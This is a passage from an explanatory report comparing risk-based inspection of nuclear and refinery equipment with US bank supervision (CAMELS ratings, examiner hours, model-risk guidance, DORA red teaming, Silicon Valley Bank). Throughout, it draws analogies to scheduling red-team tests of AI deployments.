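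The bands are also very wide. EPRI's method rates both the pressuriser and the condensate valve as medium. By the plant's own safety assessment, failure at the pressuriser matters about 60,000 times as much for core damage as failure at the valve. The grid gives the valve a high failure potential and the pressuriser a low one, and its reference probabilities for those two levels differ by a factor of 200. Even after adjusting for that difference, the pressuriser carries at least 300 times the valve's risk. An operator with time for only one inspection could not use the shared label to choose between them.

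A rating can miss a kind of harm even when every method agrees on it. All six methods rate the boron injection tank and the feedwater valve as low, but these are the only two of the five that Swedish workplace safety rules put in their stricter class, with an inspection every four years. Those rules are meant to protect workers from a burst, so they classify equipment by pressure and size. The risk-based methods cover harm that starts with damage to the reactor. Neither rating is wrong, but a low score for one kind of harm does not make the equipment safe in general. The document search might likewise score low for financial loss and high for privacy.

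The consequence ratings have another gap. The researchers reused the plant's existing figures for the pipes connected to each component. This probably works for valves, but a large tank that bursts can also flood a room or throw fragments. ENIQ thinks this did not affect the results here, since the pressuriser and tanks already had much higher consequence ratings than the valves, but it advises a fuller analysis of how complex components fail.

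### Why few rankings can be checked against failures

The failure rates behind such rankings are very uncertain. ENIQ collected published estimates for the five components. For the boron injection tank, they range from about one failure in three million years to one in 10,600 years, a factor of about 290. For the refuelling water tank, the factor is about 370. The estimates may differ partly because some sources count leaks and others count only complete breaks.

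An error of that size could change the ranking. The assessors gave the boron tank a low failure potential because they had identified no damage mechanism, and EPRI's grid associates "low" with one failure in 100 million years. The lowest published rate for the tank is about 30 times higher, which would raise both its failure potential and its overall risk to medium. The highest published rate would raise both to high. This comparison is rough because the grid's figures are for pipe ruptures, but it suggests that the unanimous low rating depends heavily on a shared assumption.

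Waiting for failures would settle the matter very slowly. A thousand such tanks would have one failure about every 11 years at the highest published rate, and about every 3,000 years at the lowest. ENIQ says that failure data are very limited, and that the Owners Group's probabilities are accurate only if the software models every damage mechanism correctly and has the right inputs, which is highly unlikely. It argues that the ranking is more trustworthy than the probabilities when engineers compare sections of the same piping system, because the sections have a lot in common. This argument seems reasonable, but it hasn't been shown by a test, and it offers less support for comparing a valve with a pressure vessel.

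Refineries have far more equipment and more leaks, so the test should be easier there. But if a plant inspects its top-ranked vessels and repairs them in time, the leaks will come from lower down the list, making a good ranking look bad. Kaley credits RP 581 with a large fall in leaks, but better maintenance or new safety rules could also have contributed. The fall also doesn't show whether the method put the right equipment first.

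Poor inspection could also make the result misleading. In the 1970s and 1980s, several exercises tested how reliably teams could find flaws with ultrasound, and ENIQ says the results varied unacceptably. The industry then introduced formal tests of inspection systems. If a top-ranked pipe leaks after a clean inspection, the ranking may still have been correct, because the inspector could have missed the flaw.

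A more practical test would compare the damage assessors predicted with the damage inspectors find, since inspectors find thinning and cracks much more often than equipment fails. For a fair test, the plant would have to record its predictions in advance. It would also have to inspect some low-ranked items, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether they were in worse condition than the high-ranked ones. A company could test its ranking of AI deployments in the same way, and probably much faster, because a red-team test that takes weeks can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it.

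### Sample checks for unexpected damage

British guidance already recommends some inspections of this kind. TWI's *HSE best practice for risk-based inspection* describes the guidance, which TWI, an engineering research organisation, wrote for the Health and Safety Executive with the engineering arm of the insurer Royal & SunAlliance. It proposes that inspectors check equipment whose failure would have serious consequences by examining a few places where the assessment gives no particular reason to expect damage.

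These checks help test an assumption that the ranking cannot test by itself, namely that assessors have thought of every relevant damage mechanism. If they miss one, they give the equipment a low probability of failure and so a long interval between inspections, which makes the mistake less likely to be discovered. Where the consequence is severe, a few speculative checks can be worthwhile even though most will find nothing.

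The history of nuclear inspection supports the concern. The original fixed codes concentrated on fatigue cracks. Operators later encountered stress corrosion in reactor water, corrosion caused by microbes, and thinning caused by fast-flowing water, and the industry had to add a separate inspection programme for each. A ranking based only on the types of damage covered by the original codes would have missed all three.

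Yet the participants in the British round robin seldom planned sample checks. One likely reason is that such checks are hard to defend in a system that requires an expected problem to justify each inspection. They also expose inspectors to radiation in nuclear plants, and in any plant they take time away from inspecting equipment with known damage.

The Owners Group's method requires plants to inspect every location that is important to safety and has an active damage mechanism. For other important locations, it uses a statistical model to set the minimum number of inspections. ENIQ also recommends a balance between inspections that target known damage and inspections chosen for consequence alone.

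Sampling finds common damage much more reliably than rare damage. Suppose one weld in ten has an unexpected flaw, and inspectors always recognise it when they see it. Checking ten welds at random would find at least one flaw about 65% of the time, and checking 22 would raise that to about 90%. If only one weld in a hundred has the flaw, ten checks would find it less than 10% of the time. A few clean samples are therefore decent evidence against a widespread problem but weak evidence against an isolated one.

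Plants also need to notice when their assumptions stop being true. In other work for the Health and Safety Executive, TWI set out six steps for justifying longer intervals between internal examinations of high-hazard vessels. It advises plants to have safeguards that let them act if the expected conditions change. A vessel might hold a new fluid or run at a higher temperature, and an AI deployment might be given a new credential. The same reasoning supports testing some deployments at random, especially those that could do the most harm.

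## How bank supervisors assign examiners, model reviews and red teams

US banks must send their supervisors detailed financial reports every quarter. Supervisors still send examiners to read loan files and question managers, because the reports may be wrong and reveal little about how well the managers control risk.

Federal agencies rate and examine more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions (Morgan Lewis, *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated*, 2026). The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) divide the banks among them, and a fourth agency covers credit unions. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The agencies decide where to send examiners using ratings, an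 examination schedule set by law, and statistical models that track banks' condition between visits.

### The CAMELS rating

Examiners rate six aspects of a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The initials spell CAMELS:

- Capital: whether the bank could absorb its losses.
- Asset quality: how sound its loans and investments are.
- Management: how well its leaders control risk and comply with the law.
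- Earnings: how strong its income is.
- Liquidity: whether it could pay out cash when customers ask for it.
- Sensitivity to market risk: how much a change in interest rates or market prices would hurt it.

They then give the bank a composite rating, also from 1 to 5, based on judgement rather than an average. Under the rules in force since 1996, examiners give the Management rating "special consideration", so two banks with the same capital, loans and profits can receive different composites if one seems badly run.

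Supervisors call a bank rated 4 or 5 a "problem bank" and watch it more closely. A poor rating can also raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums or block a merger, according to the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks. The ratings are confidential, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that banks generally cannot challenge them in public.

### How often examiners must visit

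The Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months. A bank can go 18 months if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has less than $3 billion in assets.
- It holds enough capital to count as "well capitalized".
- Its composite rating is 1 or 2, and its last examiners found it well managed.
- It faces no formal enforcement proceeding or order.
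- Nobody has acquired control of it in the past 12 months.

Congress raised the asset limit for the longer examination cycle from $1 billion to $3 billion in 2018. For a thousand qualifying banks, the longer cycle cuts examinations by a third, from 1,000 a year to about 667. Federal agencies can save more time by accepting a state agency's examination in alternate cycles.

As at the French gas plant, the law sets only the maximum time between examinations, and supervisors can always come sooner. The limit makes them spend time at banks where they expect to find nothing wrong, but it also ensures that every bank is re-examined before long, including any that the last examiners misjudged. The condition about a change of control is there because a new owner makes the old rating less reliable, much as a new credential makes an old red team report less reliable.

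Supervisors have more freedom over examinations beyond the legal minimum, and some have begun to use it. In September 2025 the OCC reorganised its examiners into three groups and raised the size at which a bank faces the toughest examinations. Bloomberg Government's *Some Large Regional Banks Face Lighter Touch in OCC Shake-Up* (2025) reported that this could ease oversight of some of the largest regional lenders. The next month the OCC announced that it would drop fixed examination requirements for community banks unless the law imposed them.

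### Watching banks between visits

A bank can deteriorate a lot in 18 months, so the agencies also run statistical models on the quarterly accounts. The FDIC's long-running model is SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating). Its designers compared banks' past accounts with the ratings that examiners later gave them, and found that downgrades tended to follow certain financial ratios, including those showing low capital, overdue loans, loan losses and weak income. The model applies those patterns to each bank's latest accounts to estimate the rating that examiners would give if they visited now.

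The FDIC has used SCOR to flag any bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 and at least a 35% estimated chance of falling to 3 or worse. An analyst then reviews the bank and can contact its managers, bring the next examination forward or conclude that the flag was a false alarm. The Federal Reserve uses a similar model.

Supervisors can run these models on every bank at once with little effort, but the results depend on what banks report. The models cannot detect a fraud that leaves the accounts looking healthy, and they reflect poor management only once it affects the figures. An equivalent for AI deployments would be an automatic check of logs and permissions that alerts a tester when something changes. It could likewise flag only what the logs record.

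### The dispute over management

In May 2026 the agencies proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), keeps the six components but makes the composite depend more on a bank's finances. Comments closed on 17 August. The main changes concern management:

- Examiners would no longer give the Management rating special consideration.
- They would generally rate management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness caused "material financial risk". Unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or significant lawbreaking could also justify such a rating.
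- They would stop rating managers on succession plans or on how they respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.
- Findings from specialist reviews, such as reviews of a bank's information systems, would affect the rating only if they bore on its financial condition, posed a material financial risk or involved significant lawbreaking.
- Examiners who wanted to consider a factor outside the published list would have to show that it was critical and document why.

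The Federal Reserve had already loosened its separate rating system for the largest bank holding companies in November 2025. A company can now count as well managed even if one of its three component ratings is the milder of two "deficient" grades.

Banks complain that examiners use the Management rating to dictate how to run a bank. The Bank Policy Institute says a financially strong bank can get a poor rating for disobeying examiners, even though the other five components already take management into account. It wants the agencies to go further and abolish the rating, or replace it with one for operational risks and internal controls.

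The agencies accept part of this. They analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that management was the most influential component, particularly in recent years. They argue that their changes would direct attention to the problems most likely to cause a bank to fail, and would let banks know what examiners expect. But they also defend the rating system, citing their review of academic research, which found that CAMELS ratings contain important information about banks that the public accounts do not.

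That finding can also support the case against the reform. An examiner's view of the managers is one of the few parts of the rating that can't be calculated from the accounts, so it may provide much of the extra information. As Consumer Finance Monitor notes, critics may argue that supervision inevitably involves such judgements and would suffer if they counted for less. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

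The influence of the Management rating does not show that examiners give it too much weight. Researchers would have to test whether poor Management ratings precede trouble at banks whose finances still look sound. The proposal to ignore how managers respond to recommendations seems the hardest to defend as a way of setting priorities. If the team behind the payments agent had not fixed the problems that last year's red team found, the agent would deserve an earlier retest even if it had never lost any money.

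### Where the examiners' hours go

Rules based on ratings and calendars do not show how supervisors actually spend their time. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses the weekly time records of Federal Reserve supervisory staff from 1998 to 2014. It matches their hours to the confidential ratings and later performance of about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), each with at least $1 billion in assets. The records cover all twelve Federal Reserve districts only from 2006.

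The average company received about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, somewhat less than one full-time supervisor would provide. Companies with more than $10 billion in assets received about three times the average and four examinations a year. Smaller ones received about a fifth of the average and less than one examination a year, partly because simple, well-rated holding companies below $10 billion need an examination only every two years. Hours rose almost in proportion to size. They also rose with risk, with companies rated 4 or 5 receiving more than three times as many hours as those rated 1.

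#### Whether the hours do any good

Supervisors spend the most time at banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison of banks would make supervision look harmful. A company that compared its AI deployments this way might likewise find the most incidents among those it had tested most intensively.

To get around this, the researchers found three factors that affect how many hours a bank receives but are unrelated to its own condition. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. The largest banks in a district get more attention than banks of the same size elsewhere. Banks on the two-year cycle get most of their hours in examination years, and earlier examinations determine which years those are.

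All three gave consistent results. Doubling a bank's hours lowered its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks rated 4 or 5, the reduction was about 8 points. "Severe stress" means failure or a rating of 4 or 5, so the measure partly depends on supervisors' own judgment. However, the effects were similarly large for outright failure and for very low profits, which do not depend on an examiner's opinion.

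#### The trade-off in the model

The researchers then built a model of how a supervisor with a fixed number of hours divides them. In simplified form:

chance of distress = Φ(riskiness − γ × intensity)

intensity = log(hours) − α × log(assets)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. γ measures how effective supervision is, and α measures how quickly the work grows with a bank's size. The supervisor weights each bank by how much its distress would matter, then divides the hours among banks to minimize the weighted sum of their probabilities of distress.

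Hours are best divided when moving one from any bank to any other brings no gain. In this model, each bank's hours are then proportional to its weight multiplied by the height of the bell curve at its score. Suppose three banks matter equally, and their chances of distress, after supervision, are 0.5%, 5% and 20%. The second bank is ten times as likely as the first to get into trouble but should receive only about seven times the hours. The third is 40 times as likely as the first but should receive only about 19 times the hours. Dividing hours in proportion to probability times consequence would therefore give the riskiest banks too many. The exact ratios depend on the bell curve, but the more general reason is that hours have diminishing returns.

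The researchers compared this ideal with what supervisors did, and estimated α at about 0.6. At that value, a bank ten times larger needs only about four times the hours for the same intensity of supervision, but supervisors gave such banks close to ten times the hours. In the model, they do this because they care disproportionately about large banks, whose failure could damage the wider economy.

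Supervisors gave risky banks more time than safe ones, but they responded to risk less strongly than would be optimal under the model. The researchers estimate that a preference for safer banks weakened the response by about 30%. Supervisors may have exaggerated the small chance that a safe bank would fail, or underestimated the danger at a risky one. The model may also omit a good reason for their choice, since the researchers inferred the preference from whatever the model's other terms left unexplained.

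Eisenbach (2016), summarizing an earlier version of the paper, reported that when distress at other banks required more staff time, supervisors took the hours from small banks, not large ones. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about 50% and roughly halved the share of time it spent on smaller banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift in time lowered risk at large banks but raised it by more at small ones, so average risk rose. They also estimate that distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10% lower if the Federal Reserve had started 2007 with its 2014 staffing.

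The shift could still be right despite the higher average, because an average counts a small bank's distress as heavily as a large one's, although the large one could do far more damage. The researchers say the answer depends on how much society values each outcome. Their finding about districts is easier to act on. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises its own district with its own staff, and some are more short of examiner time than others, so the Federal Reserve could reduce average distress by sharing examiners across districts. A company whose divisions each keep their own red team may be wasting testing hours in the same way.

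### Which models get a full review

Banks also have to ration their own reviewers. A large bank uses many statistical models to set prices, approve loans and measure risk, and specialists check (or "validate") them. In April 2026 the three banking agencies replaced their 2011 advice on this work with new guidance (SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's numbering), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

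Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the assessment starts with a model's exposure and purpose, which together determine its materiality. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

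The bank then considers inherent risk, which comes from the model itself: its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and any limits on its data. The overall risk is the inherent risk judged in the light of materiality. Three invented models show how this could work:

| Model | Model exposure | Purpose | Inherent risk | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage defaults | Loan decisions across a $20 billion portfolio | Managing credit risk | Moderate | Full validation and close monitoring |
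| Capital for a small loan book | A $200 million portfolio | Meeting a regulatory requirement | Low | Thorough review, because of its purpose |
| Visits to branches | Staff rotas at a few branches | Convenience | High: complex, with poor data | Identify it and watch it |

As the second model shows, either high exposure or an important purpose can make a model material under SR 26-2. In RP 581, by contrast, a very low probability can offset a high consequence, or the reverse. The third model is the most likely to be wrong, but a bank can skip a full review of it because little depends on it.

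A bank should still monitor an immaterial model's performance and the conditions that could make it material later. If managers began using the branch forecast to decide which branches to close, the model would need a proper review even though its code hadn't changed. Similarly, a company could give its document search only a light check until someone connected it to the payments system.

The agencies also advise banks to consider the combined risk of all their models. Several models may rely on the same data or assumption, so one error can affect them all, even if each model is immaterial alone. When a bank has to use a model before anyone has validated it, the guidance advises the bank to tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A company with a long queue for red teaming could similarly keep an untested agent's spending limit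 low until the testers reach it.

SR 26-2 supplies no scores, thresholds or required hours, so two banks could follow it carefully and classify the same model differently. The agencies accept this because a similar model can pose different risks at different banks, but outsiders will find it hard to check a bank's choices.

#### AI outside the guidance

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the chatbot, the document search, the coding agent and the payments agent would all fall outside it. Banks should still use their general risk management to choose controls for such systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concluded that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

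According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, nearly eight months later.

Supervisors have begun to examine banks' use of AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter supervision of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). In September, the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

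The OCC went furthest on 4 November, when it published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. The title uses the US government's new official term for AI. The OCC suggests that banks classify each use by the consequences of failure, how much agency they give the AI and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk, because a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

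Under the OCC's framework, examiners are to adjust their work to the materiality of each use, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. It applies the logic of SR 26-2 to agents and adds autonomy, which matters little for a model that only produces estimates. It is too new for anyone to know whether different examiners would put the same agent in the same tier.

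### Red teams for Europe's financial firms

European regulators already require red teaming at only some financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets two levels of security testing for banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms. All but the very smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, using methods such as vulnerability scans. Authorities select a much smaller group for threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team copies the methods of attackers who might plausibly target the firm. The red team attacks live systems, and the firm's defenders do not know a test is under way.

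#### How authorities choose

Under Article 26 of DORA, authorities consider the effect a firm's failure would have on the financial sector, any threat to financial stability, and the firm's technology risks and maturity. The European Commission's detailed rules of 2025 turn these factors into a starting list of firms. The list includes banks that regulators have designated as systemically important, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades), securities depositories, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the past two years. It also includes leading trading venues and large insurers that meet further criteria.

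An authority can remove a firm from the list if the firm's impact and risks do not justify a test, and can add one that the thresholds miss. In both cases it considers factors such as how easily other firms could replace the firm's services, how complex the firm's systems are and how much the firm depends on outside suppliers. Consequence therefore decides most cases, and the authority corrects the result using its judgement about technology. This is simpler than scoring every firm, and a firm can usually predict whether it will be on the list. However, a firm just below a threshold may not be tested even though it is easier to attack than one just above it.

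Low security maturity can be a reason to delay testing a firm, even if it makes a breach more likely. An elaborate test would mostly confirm weaknesses that a simple scan could find, so the authority may do better to make the firm fix those first. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that keeps no logs and has far more permissions than it needs.

#### How often, and by whom

Selected firms must undergo a test at least every three years, though the authority can ask for a longer or shorter interval based on the firm's risk. Each test covers several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. A bank's payments agent would be in scope only if it supported one of the chosen functions.

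The firm hires and pays the testers, while staff at the authority follow the test and approve its scope. The red team's active phase must last at least 12 weeks. An outside team normally needs a manager with five years' relevant experience and at least two other testers with two years' experience each. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attacks together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they found.

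Firms can use their own staff as testers if the authority approves and finds no conflict of interest, but they must bring in outside testers for every third test. The eurozone's most significant banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. Every firm must also use an outside provider for the intelligence about likely attackers on which the red team bases its scenarios.

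These minimums imply that one test would take roughly 36 person-weeks if all three members of a team worked full time for 12 weeks. Spread over three years, that is 12 person-weeks a year, so a hundred firms would need about 25 full-time testers. This estimate leaves out preparation and reporting, and a team may not work on one test full time. Even so, 36 person-weeks is 12 times the three weeks that METR's tester spent on part of Anthropic's monitoring system. The labour required helps to explain why authorities reserve these tests for firms whose failure would hurt many others.

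## How well bank ratings predict failure, and how banks and plants compare

The FDIC lists every insured US bank that fails, and researchers inside the regulatory agencies can match that list to the confidential ratings examiners gave beforehand. They can therefore test whether the banks rated riskiest are the ones that later fail, a test the plant comparisons lack. How well the ratings predict failure depends on how far ahead one looks and how old the rating is.

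### The last year before failure

The largest recent test is *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. It covers more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 commercial banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of the banks failed.

In the year before a failure, 70% of ratings were 5 and 17% were 4. Only 7% were 1 or 2, compared with 89% among banks in general. A bank rated 5 had a 30% chance of failing within three years. The chance was 6% for a bank rated 4 and close to zero for a bank rated 1 or 2.

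The researchers also compared the ratings with models that use banks' public accounts. They used the AUC, which is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen bank that failed had a worse score than a randomly chosen bank that survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the results below, each model learned only from years before the ones it predicted.

| Time until failure | Rating | Loan growth | Accounts, including loan growth | Rating and accounts together |
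|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 2 to 3 years | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 4 to 5 years | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Even with an AUC of 0.96, most of the banks that a supervisor flags using ratings will survive the year. The supervisor could identify about 90% of the coming year's failures while wrongly flagging about 5% of the survivors. Only about 0.3% of banks fail in a typical year, so among 10,000 banks the supervisor would catch about 26 of 29 failures and wrongly flag about 500 survivors. The flagged list is therefore excellent for deciding where to send examiners, but being on it is a poor reason to close a bank.

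The one-year result is also partly circular. Supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, so a rating of 5 may reflect a closure that they already expect. Supervisors can also save a badly rated bank by making it raise capital, which biases the result in the other direction, as repairs do with plants. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

### Several years ahead

A bank's loan growth alone, taken from its public accounts, predicts failure four to five years ahead better than its rating does. Banks whose loans grew fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, but examiners gave them only slightly worse ratings. The share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed low from 2000 to 2007, while lending was growing unusually fast.

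Correia and colleagues suggest two reasons. Examiners, like investors, may overlook bad outcomes in good times. They may also hesitate to restrain a growing bank, because doing so causes serious economic and political harm if the bank turns out to be sound. In either case, the rating mostly describes trouble that has already begun. A red team report has a similar limit. If the coding agent passed its test last spring and has gained users and tools every month since, its growth may predict next year's problems better than the old result does.

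The Management rating, which the agencies propose to restrict, seems to help predict how banks will do. Gaul and Jones (2021), two economists at the OCC, studied ratings from 1984 to 2020 and found that both the composite and the Management component had significant power to predict banks' later performance and risk. This is evidence that examiners' views of managers should count, though it doesn't settle how much.

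### How fast a rating goes stale

Before a 1991 law required regular examinations, many banks went several years without one, so Cole and Gunther (1995) could compare fresh ratings with old ones in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*. They checked the latest ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 against the 244 failures between April 1988 and March 1990. The ratings did not yet include the S in CAMELS, which stands for sensitivity to market risk.

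For comparison, they built a statistical model from seven figures in each bank's accounts: its capital, income, securities, large deposits, seriously overdue loans, loans no longer earning interest, and foreclosed property. They fitted the model to earlier failures and then applied it to the accounts for the end of 1987. They used each method to list the 10% of banks most likely to fail, and counted how many of the actual failures were on each list.

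| Financial data behind the rating | Banks | Failures found by ratings | Failures found by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

The ratings predicted failure as accurately as the model only when none was more than about two quarters old. Across all 9,880 banks, a supervisor who examined the 988 with the worst ratings would have reached about 181 of the 244 that failed. Using the model to choose the 988 would have raised that to about 215. The difference was largest among the banks with the oldest ratings, whose accounts already showed trouble that no examiner had visited to record.

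The comparison somewhat favors the model. Examiners use only five grades, so the researchers had to rank the banks within each grade by averaging their component ratings, which examiners never meant to be averaged. The model also depends on examiners, because they make banks correct the accounts it uses. Correia and colleagues found that a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported capital downward just after an examination, and only a 2% chance of revising it upward. Without examinations, the accounts would probably become less reliable and the model less accurate.

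Hirtle and Lopez reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about old ratings. *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions* (Lopez, 1999) reports their finding that the private information from an examination stayed useful for 6 to 12 quarters in data from 1989 to 1995.

The two findings are compatible. Cole and Gunther found that an old rating usually doesn't beat fresh accounts, while Hirtle and Lopez found that it still adds information when the fresh accounts are available. The AUC results are consistent with both, since adding the rating to the accounts improves forecasts two to three years ahead even though the rating alone does worse than the accounts.

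Hirtle and Lopez, however, tested how well old ratings predict a bank's current rating, not how well they predict failure. If examiners are reluctant to change the grade their predecessors gave, an old rating will predict the new one even when it no longer describes the bank. Three years is therefore probably a high estimate of how long a finding lasts.

Outdated ratings may be less of a problem now than in the 1980s. Supervisors keep ratings more current for banks in trouble by examining them more often. In the 2000–2023 data, the average examination began 415 days after the previous one, but the average was 177 days for banks within a year of failure. When Correia and colleagues looked only at dates on which examiners had just visited, the ratings were about as accurate as in the full data.

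Models based on accounts also become less accurate over time. Gaul, Jones and Uysal (2019), in *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings*, used data from 1984 to 2015 to try to predict which of about 6,000 national banks would have a rating of 3 or worse within a year. A simple logit model, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, did at least as well as four more elaborate models, and combining all five helped only modestly. Every model's accuracy declined in the years before the 2008 crisis and dropped sharply just after it. Using a more complicated model did not protect supervisors against a change in how banks got into trouble or in how examiners judged them.

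Such models also require data on past failures. Cole and Gunther say 50 to 100 failures are needed, but only 11 US banks failed in 1994. A company with four AI deployments, or even a few hundred, is unlikely to have enough comparable incidents.

### Did failed banks have good ratings?

Critics of CAMELS look back at the ratings of banks that failed. In American Banker's *It's Time to Kill CAMELS*, Richard Parsons, a former Bank of America executive, drew on more than 100 official post-mortems of failed banks. He wrote that examiners had almost always rated these banks good to excellent until shortly before they failed.

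His example is Bank of Clark County in Washington state, whose balance sheet grew by 73% between 2004 and 2007. Examiners gave it a 2 on every component, including at a full examination in June 2007. By November 2008, almost every component was a 5. Regulators closed the bank two months later, at a cost of $131 million to the insurance fund.

The larger sample partly supports this claim. Over the five years before failure, 52% of ratings were 1 or 2, so a typical failing bank looked healthy to examiners for much of that time. But the claim is wrong about the final year, when only 7% of ratings were that good. Bank of Clark County had the worst possible composite rating, or close to it, before it closed.

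Parsons's method also leaves out the banks that survived. Most banks are rated 2 at any given time, and hardly any of them fail within three years. Official post-mortems can't show this because they cover only failures, and only those that cost the fund a lot of money. A company that reviewed only its AI incidents would have the same problem. It might find that most of the deployments involved had been in a low tier, but only because most deployments are.

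More usefully, he observes that the failed banks had grown too fast. The ratings in the New York Fed data missed the same warning sign.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the best-known recent failure, shows what supervisors do between noticing a problem and changing a rating, which the averages cannot show. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

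Correia and colleagues give Silicon Valley Bank's rating as 2, which was out of date by the time the bank failed. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) shows that examiners gave it a composite of 2 in 2019, 2020 and 2021, with a 1 for liquidity each time. In August 2022 they lowered the composite and Management ratings to 3 and liquidity to 2, and those ratings still stood when the bank collapsed seven months later. A 3 indicates concern, but it is far from the 5 that most failing banks have in their last year.

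The inspector general's account shows how much supervisors knew while the ratings were better than that:

- In March 2019, examiners warned that the bank relied on investment firms whose deposits could move suddenly. They still gave it the top grade for liquidity because it had plenty of liquid assets.
- In early 2021, supervisors considered lowering the Management rating and seeking a formal agreement over weak information technology. They decided to monitor the bank's progress instead.
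- In late 2021, a new team for large banks found basic weaknesses in the bank's plans for a cash shortage and proposed a lower liquidity rating. Officials put off the decision for six months to collect more evidence, because the previous team had given good ratings only four months earlier.
- In June 2022, the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff named the bank's parent among the companies with the largest unrealised losses and put it on a watch list.
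- In November 2022, examiners told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. They proposed a 3 for sensitivity to market risk but planned to issue it in early 2023.
- In February 2023, staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that the unrealised losses had reached 110% of the bank's capital the previous autumn.

On 9 March 2023, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and requests for another $100 billion were waiting for the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, before examiners had issued the planned downgrade. The FDIC later estimated the loss to the insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

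#### Where the hours went

Supervisors met the required examination frequency throughout, so setting a minimum was not enough. Part of the problem was how examiners spent their time. BETR, a Federal Reserve scoping model, calculates recommended examination hours for each type of risk. Its recommendation for Silicon Valley Bank in 2019 was 4,870 hours, including 3,920 for credit risk and 50 for liquidity. The 2020 recommendation for liquidity was again 50 hours, about 1% of the total.

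An official told the inspector general that the Federal Reserve had developed BETR for community banks and tested it only against their experience in the 2008 crisis. Community banks usually fail because of bad loans, so the model directed examiners to the loans of a bank that later failed because of its bonds and deposits. Examiners spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, more than BETR recommended, but their hours fell while the bank doubled in size. Some staff thought they could overrule the model, while others thought they couldn't.

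Supervisors also cancelled five planned examinations in 2020. They had ranked banks by how directly the pandemic threatened their customers, and a bank that served technology companies looked safe. The ranking was reasonable for that one danger, but it took examiners away from a bank that faced several others.

Silicon Valley Bank also changed tiers late. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and a bank had to average that amount over four quarters. Silicon Valley Bank first passed $100 billion in December 2020 but did not change programmes until June 2021. Its new supervisory team was not fully staffed until August 2022, when the bank had $211 billion. A threshold based on past size leaves the fastest-growing institutions with too little supervision for the longest time.

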